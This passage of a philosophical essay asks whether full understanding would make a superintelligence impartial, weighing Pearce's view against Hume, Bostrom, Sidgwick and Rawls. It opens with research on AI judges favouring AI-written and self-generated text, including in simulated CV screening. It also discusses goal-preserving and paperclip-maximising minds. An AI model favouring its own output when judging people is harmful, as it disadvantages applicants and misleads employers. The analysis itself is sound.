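| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The models favoured AI text more than people did in five of the six comparisons, and by far the most for products. There was almost no difference for films described by GPT-3.5.

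Some of the judges also tended to choose whichever item came first. GPT-4 did so for 73 per cent of the films. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, which stops this habit from favouring either author, but it can still hide part of a preference. Suppose a model picks the first item automatically 80 per cent of the time, and on the other 20 per cent chooses the AI text nine times out of ten. Its overall rate will be

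0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58,

so a strong preference will look like a weak one.

The human comparison is the weakest part of the study. It used only thirteen assistants, and Laurito and colleagues call it preliminary. They also treat the assistants' choices as a guide to the quality of the writing, but people may be biased towards human prose. The assistants chose GPT-4's product descriptions only 36 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for the models, and some of that 53-point gap could come from the assistants' bias. The film summaries were not well matched either, because the models wrote theirs from only the title and year. Still, both product descriptions covered the same features, so the models' 89 per cent rate is hard to explain by quality alone. The models used as judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

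Researchers have also found that models favour their own output over other models' output. Feedbagel's *Study Finds AI Hiring Tools Favor AI-Generated Resumes Over Human-Written Ones* (2025) summarises an experiment in which models compared CVs, and the major models showed a self-preference of 67 to 82 per cent. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who had used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified rivals. The experimenters controlled for content quality and substantially reduced the bias by targeting the models' ability to recognise their own writing.

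A model could make these choices without caring about itself or other models, since a preference for familiar prose could produce them too. The model gained nothing when a shopper bought the product or an applicant got an interview. The effect on a person who wrote their own CV is the same either way. An employer could remove much of that effect by putting every CV into one style before the model compared them, and the model would then judge more accurately who was best qualified. That would still leave open whether an applicant's need for work should count as much as the employer's profit.

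## Whether understanding every perspective would make a mind impartial

On Pearce's view, an employer can put profit before an applicant's need for work only because she doesn't fully understand the applicant. If she did, the applicant's need would move her as much as her own needs do.

### Why Pearce expects understanding to produce kindness

Pearce begins by noting that the world seems to any conscious animal to be centred on its own body, and that the animal feels only its own pain and hunger. Natural selection favoured creatures that trusted this appearance, because one that worried equally about everybody's hunger would have left fewer offspring. But the appearance is misleading, since every other creature also seems to itself to be at the centre.

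Pearce thinks that someone who can't grasp what another creature is going through is missing a fact about the world, and that ordinary people share this failure with sociopaths to some degree. Nobody needs an argument to want their own agony to stop. He concludes that a mind with the same access to everyone's agony would have the same reason to stop all of it.

Pearce's model is a rare condition called mirror-touch synaesthesia. People who have it may feel a stab of pain when they see someone else cut a finger. He thinks the condition makes deliberate cruelty practically impossible, and he hopes that genetic engineering or linked brain scanners will give future people a much stronger form of it. He cites a 2007 study that linked the condition with empathy, but people who are more empathetic than average can still do harm.

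Pearce doesn't expect mind-reading alone to be enough. He writes that if we could all read each other's thoughts, most relationships would collapse in acrimony, because so many of those thoughts are ill-natured. More access to other minds could therefore make people less kind, and Pearce's argument gives reason to expect a good result only when the understanding is complete.

### Jane's hamburger

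Pearce defended this argument at length in the comments on *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), a LessWrong guide to the theory of rational choice. One of the guide's examples was a woman, Jane, who wants a hamburger. Posting as davidpearce, he objected that a perfectly rational agent would also weigh the cow's much stronger preference not to have its throat cut.

Suppose that Jane's hamburgers cost one cow its life, that she enjoys them 20 units more than she would enjoy veggie burgers, and that the cow loses 500 units. If she counts each unit of the cow's loss as w units of her own, the hamburgers are worth

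20 − w × 500

to her, so she should eat them if w is below 0.04. Pearce's ideal agent, whom he calls Jill, counts the cow's loss in full (w = 1) and gets −480.

Jane and Jill can agree about how much Jane would enjoy the hamburgers and how much the cow would lose. They differ only over w. Pearce's argument works only if a mind can discover the right value of w by understanding the world better, as it can discover how much a cow suffers.

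### A false belief or a preference?

Pearce maintains that Jane is mistaken in treating one here-and-now as special, since science has found nothing special about it. In *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), a collection of his replies, he calls her sense of privilege an adaptive illusion. He compares building a bias towards humans into the theory of choice to building the Earth's central position into physics.

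Yudkowsky answered that Jane has no false beliefs about being special. She may know exactly how the cow feels and accept that nothing in physics makes her special, and still work out which plan gets Jane the most hamburgers. A false belief should lead to a wrong prediction somewhere, as the belief in a stationary Earth did when Bessel measured the shift of a star, but all Jane's predictions could be right.

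The way people favour their relatives also suggests that partiality is mainly a matter of preference. Pearce mentions the idea that a person would die for two brothers or eight cousins. Brothers share half their genes by descent and cousins an eighth, so saving either group would preserve, on average, as many copies of the person's genes as the sacrifice would lose. Someone who merely had the illusion of being at the centre of the world would have no reason to care more about a brother than about a cousin. Natural selection could make people care more about closer relatives without giving them any false belief.

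Still, some cruelty depends on factual mistakes. Pearce's example is Descartes, who supposed that the dogs people cut open alive were machines that cried out without feeling anything. Correcting such a mistake can change what even a fairly selfish person does. If Jane's w is 0.1 and she thinks the cow loses 100 units, the hamburgers are worth 20 − 10 = 10 to her. If she learns that the cow loses 500, they are worth 20 − 50 = −30, so she will stop eating them even though w has not changed. So a mind that cared even slightly about others would treat them better if it understood them better, as long as the stakes for them were high enough.

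Pearce's best argument that w can be mistaken is about Jane's own future. A commenter called IlyaShpitser had said that people who favour themselves aren't irrational, though they may be bastards. Pearce asked him about someone who steals from their own pension fund. A woman who spends all her savings can't feel the poverty of the pensioner she will become, just as a slaveholder can't feel her slaves' longing to be free. If it is irrational to ignore a stronger preference just because one can't feel it now, both women are irrational.

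Another commenter, khafra, replied that it isn't arbitrary to treat a person as a single agent over a lifetime, because people who do so can make enforceable contracts and will outcompete those who don't. Pearce objected that this makes rationality a matter of power, since the slaves' preferences would be ignored only because the slaves couldn't enforce them. That criticism is fair, but the comparison with pensions can also be used against Pearce. Someone who doubts that the slaveholder is irrational could decide that the spendthrift isn't irrational either, and just cares very little about her old age.

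Pearce adds that nobody has to believe in moral facts to weigh preferences impartially. He is right, because anyone can choose to set w at 1. But his claim that choosing a lower number is a mistake still depends on the norm of equal weight.

### The torturer who understands his victim

A torturer who knows what his victim fears most will hurt her more. Pearce himself says in *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?* that partial and selective empathy makes people better interrogators and torturers. He also accepts that psychopaths know their victims suffer and can often predict people better than those people can predict themselves.

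Pearce replied on LessWrong that such understanding is incomplete. He was answering a commenter who had burned ants with a magnifying glass and enjoyed it partly because he was sure they were suffering. Pearce suggested that the sight had released opioids in the commenter's brain, which mixed pleasure into his impression of the ants' experience. Pearce argued that this made the impression inaccurate, because panic contains no pleasure. If a psychopath could represent another creature's experience as though it were his own, Pearce wrote, hurting it "would be like harming himself".

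But a torturer's pleasure need not be part of his picture of the victim. A football fan who enjoys seeing the rival supporters cry is happy because he knows they are unhappy. A sadist's w is negative, so the more accurately he understands how bad his victim's pain is, the more he enjoys it.

A woman who has had a kidney stone knows what one feels like, and she may still be glad when her worst enemy gets one. Pearce could answer that her memory of the pain is fainter than the pain itself. Suppose, then, that a device makes a torturer feel everything his victim feels, as she feels it. He now has an excellent reason to end his own pain, but he could do that by switching off the device, without stopping the torture.

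In a 1981 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues, people watched a woman who seemed to be receiving painful electric shocks. They could offer to take her place, and some were free to stop watching. Among those who could leave, most who thought they had little in common with her left, while most who thought she was like them offered to take the shocks. Batson concluded that concern for another person is different from a wish to end one's own distress. A device that copied pain would not necessarily supply the concern that the helpers had.

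Even with the device on, the torturer has to know whose pain he is feeling, or he might bandage his own arm instead of his victim's. Once he knows the pain is hers, he can ask again why he should care about it for her sake.

The commenter Kyre imagined a "Cow Satan" who has virtually experienced being slaughtered and understands a cow's wish to live better than any cow does, but gives that wish no weight. Pearce thought such a being impossible, and compared two minds that fully understood each other and still disagreed to two mirror-touch synaesthetes having a fist fight.

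Another commenter, shminux, described how to build such a mind by separating the part that simulates other creatures from the part that chooses, so that the simulations supply predictions but never motives. Pearce could object that the mind as a whole would then fail to understand the cow. But that would define understanding an experience as including being moved by it, which would make his premise true by definition. Omohundro's argument about self-improvement also implies that a mind would protect its goals from change, so a mind with other goals would then have a reason to avoid complete understanding.

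### Minds that feel nothing

Pearce's conclusion does not cover every superintelligence, because he doubts that digital computers can have the kind of experience it requires. When someone watches a red ball roll across the floor, separate groups of brain cells respond to its colour, shape and movement, but the person sees a single ball. The binding problem is the question of how the brain does this. Some brain injuries disrupt this ability, as in people with simultanagnosia, who can see only one object at a time.

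Pearce conjectures that brains solve the problem through quantum effects, which join the activity of many cells into one state. A digital computer carries out many separate operations, and he thinks these cannot add up to one experience, just as the people of China could not become a single mind by talking to each other. In *Full-Spectrum Superintelligence*, he says the same of large language models and calls all such systems "zombies".

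Pearce acknowledges that this is not a mainstream view. The physicist Max Tegmark has estimated that the brain's warmth would destroy such quantum states within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, which most critics consider far too short to be useful for thinking. Pearce replies that experiments could test his conjecture. There is no agreed explanation of how the brain produces a unified experience, so it is hard to be confident about whether computers could produce one too.

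If Pearce is right about computers, his argument does not reassure us about superintelligent software. He writes that a digital system might fill the universe with bliss or misery without the slightest insight into the difference. His full-spectrum superintelligence would combine such software with brain implants and genetically altered biological minds.

If Pearce is wrong, some software might have unified experience, but it might not share anyone else's. When a blog reposted part of his essay under the title *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, a reader, G. Gordon Worley III, objected that the argument assumes a human way of understanding others. In his view, people feel empathy because they model other minds with the same machinery they use to model themselves. A superintelligence might use separate machinery and predict our pain without feeling it.

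### Can any goal go with any intelligence?

The opposing view goes back at least to the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that people can use reason to learn what is true and how to get what they want, but that reason can't by itself make them want anything. In his view, a desire is unreasonable only if it depends on a false belief, as when a thirsty man wants to drink a glass of acid he thinks is water, or if it leads someone to choose means that won't work. Hume concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger", or to accept one's own ruin to spare a stranger the slightest unease.

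Hume thought sympathy was a natural part of human psychology, and he was not recommending selfishness. But a mind with a different psychology might have no sympathy.

Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, applies a similar idea to artificial minds. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. Yudkowsky gave Pearce the example of a machine that wants only paperclips. For every action a that it could take, the machine calculates

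expected paperclips = Σ P(outcome | a) × paperclips in that outcome,

and then it takes the action with the highest total. Everything the machine knows, including how people feel, goes into the probabilities. If it learns more, its predictions improve, but it still counts paperclips. A programmer could replace "paperclips" with "hamburgers for Jane" or "everyone's welfare" and leave the rest of the program alone.

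The formula makes it hard to see why such a machine would be impossible, but it doesn't show how likely anyone is to build one. The methods that produce intelligent machines might tend to give them particular goals. Bostrom writes "almost any" because some goals, such as wanting to be stupid, fit badly with intelligence.

Pearce accepted that a machine without feelings might behave like this, but he objected to the idea that a machine could discover what agony is like and remain indifferent. He argued that being disturbing is part of what agony is, so no mind could understand it without being disturbed, though he admitted he was "not at all confident" about minds that value paperclips.

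Yudkowsky held a view like Pearce's until 2003. He later argued that the view is appealing because people experience their own motivation to seek happiness as a property of happiness itself, so they imagine that another mind that fully understands happiness would feel the same motivation. Even if this explanation is wrong, Pearce's argument has a gap. Agony is terrible for whoever feels it, but it doesn't follow that it matters to everyone who knows about it.

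### Objections from moral realists

Moral realists believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks or wants. If they are right, a mind that knew everything would know these moral facts too. A LessWrong commenter called pragmatist defended Pearce on these grounds, arguing that if harming cows really is bad, a mind with accurate beliefs must believe so. Larks, another commenter, replied that we should believe moral facts if there are any, but that this does not show that there are any, or that they require giving cows equal weight.

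Derek Parfit, one of the best-known moral realists, offered an example against Hume's view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to what happens to him on future Tuesdays. The man would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows the Tuesday operation will hurt more and that he will hate it when it comes. His choice rests on no false belief, yet it seems irrational. If so, a preference can be mistaken even when all the beliefs behind it are true, and favouring oneself might be another such mistake.

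Bostrom discusses this example and leaves open whether the man is irrational. His argument requires only that the man could be intelligent, and someone with this quirk could still be a brilliant engineer. Similarly, Bostrom thinks his thesis could hold even if there were moral facts that would motivate every fully rational mind, because a superintelligence might be excellent at planning and still lack the ability to grasp those facts.

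A realist can reply that such a mind would not be superintelligent in every domain, because ethics is one of them. Pearce says much the same about a machine ignorant of pain. But withholding the word "superintelligent" from a very powerful planner would not make anyone safer from it. Parfit's example also helps Pearce less than it seems to, because it is hard to think of a reason to treat Tuesdays differently, whereas many people think the difference between one's own life and someone else's matters.

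### Sidgwick's conflict between two kinds of reason

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick was a moral realist who wanted reason to support impartiality, but he concluded that it might support selfishness equally well. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he argued that from what he called the point of view of the universe, one individual's good is no more important than another's. He also argued that a rational being should aim at good in general, and so should give other people's good as much weight as their own. This impartiality is close to what Pearce expects of a superintelligence.

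However, Sidgwick saw that an egoist could escape this argument. If the egoist says that his happiness is good from the universe's point of view, someone can point out that other people's happiness must be just as good. But if he claims only that he ought to pursue his own happiness, this objection doesn't apply, because he has said nothing about what is good from that point of view. Sidgwick thought that the difference between one person and another was real and fundamental, and that it was reasonable for people to care especially about how their own lives went.

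Let u(i, t) be the welfare of person i at time t. Three ways of choosing then differ only in what they add up:

- living for the moment: u(me, now)
- egoism: the sum of u(me, t) over all times
- universal benevolence: the sum of u(i, t) over all people and all times

An egoist cares equally about every time in their own life, but not equally about every person. Sidgwick noticed that anyone who asks why they should make sacrifices for other people can also ask why they should make sacrifices for their own future. Pearce's comparison between slaves and pensioners uses the same parallel. But Sidgwick did not think the parallel refuted egoism, and he never found a way to choose between egoism and benevolence when they conflict. If someone can save ten strangers only by dying, benevolence requires the sacrifice and egoism normally forbids it. He called this conflict the dualism of practical reason.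 He thought it would disappear if a just God rewarded people for doing their duty, but he could not prove that such a God exists.

A mind that could see every perspective would still face Sidgwick's problem. It could know how much good each choice would do for everyone and still have to decide whether to pursue the good of all or its own good.

### Using evolution against egoism

The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer tried to resolve the conflict in *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012). They proposed trusting a moral intuition most when it still seems self-evident after careful reflection, other careful thinkers independently agree, and no evolutionary or similar process would explain why people believe it whether or not it is true.

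Egoism fails the last test because ancestors who looked after themselves left more descendants, so people would find egoism convincing whether or not it was true. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that universal benevolence passes, because creatures that cared as much about strangers as about themselves would have left fewer descendants. They suggest that humans evolved a general ability to reason because it was useful, and that this ability led some people to benevolence, as it led others to advanced mathematics.

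The argument works only if egoism is a belief. A person who thinks reason permits selfishness has a belief that an evolutionary explanation might discredit. But someone who just wants things for herself has only a desire, and explaining where a desire came from doesn't make it false.

Guy Kahane raised a more damaging objection in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014). Natural selection can also explain why people think that suffering is bad, since creatures that didn't mind injury would soon have died out. If an evolutionary explanation discredits egoism, it should discredit this conviction too, and benevolence would then give us no reason to prevent suffering. If we can defend the conviction in spite of its origin, we may be able to defend partiality in a similar way.

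Singer and de Lazari-Radek can answer that people in pain know directly that it is bad, so this conviction doesn't depend on evolution. That is plausible, but an egoist already agrees that his own pain is bad. He can't learn from experiencing it that a stranger's pain gives him an equally strong reason to act. Pearce has the same difficulty, because he dismisses self-preference as a product of natural selection while relying on feelings of pleasure and pain that natural selection also shaped.

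### What impartial minds could disagree about

Suppose that a superintelligence did become impartial. It has to choose between an outcome in which Ann has a welfare of 10 and Ben has 0, and one in which they have 4 each. Whatever rule it uses, its answer mustn't change if Ann and Ben swap places. Many rules meet this condition, including these three:

| Rule | 10 and 0 | 4 and 4 | Better outcome |
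|---|---|---|---|
| Add up welfare | 10 | 8 | 10 and 0 |
| Look at the worst-off person | 0 | 4 | 4 and 4 |
| Add up the square roots of welfare | 3.16 | 4 | 4 and 4 |

The square-root rule counts everyone's welfare but gives more weight to gains for people who have little. Its exponent is 0.5, but any exponent between 0 and 1 would also give them more weight. The verdict changes at an exponent of about 0.76, where 10 to that power equals twice 4 to that power. An exponent of 0.7 therefore favours equality, while 0.8 favours the larger total, though both are impartial between Ann and Ben.

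Imagining oneself in both positions doesn't settle which outcome is better. The economist John Harsanyi argued that an impartial person should choose as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. By that rule, Ann and Ben's first outcome is better, because its expected welfare is 5 and the second's is 4. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), also asked people to choose principles for their society without knowing who they would be. But he argued that they shouldn't rely on probabilities in such an important choice, and should make the worst position as good as possible.

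Ben gets nothing in return for his 0, unlike a person who accepts a painful year of training for a better career. A mind that experienced both Ann's and Ben's lives as its own might still be tempted to add them together, as if they belonged to one person. Rawls objected that utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by total welfare, doesn't take the distinction between persons seriously. Pearce would welcome the loss of this distinction, because he thinks a superintelligence would see through our ordinary idea of a separate, lasting self. Understanding how Ann and Ben feel does not establish this further philosophical claim.

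Impartial minds could also disagree about what matters morally. In *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?*, Pearce asks whether three kinds of utilitarian could agree on a policy for the cosmos. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, so they might have to fill space with matter arranged to feel nothing but pleasure. Negative utilitarians care about preventing suffering, and preference utilitarians care about giving people what they want. Pearce thinks most people in these two groups would be indifferent to the extra pleasure.

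Pearce concedes that a full-spectrum superintelligence might even convert human beings into such matter. When shminux asked for the odds, he said only that they were greater than one in a million. Many people would hate the idea of losing their lives and projects in exchange for endless pleasure. A superintelligence could understand exactly how strongly they felt and how blissful they would be afterwards, and still have to decide whether their wishes or their pleasure mattered more.
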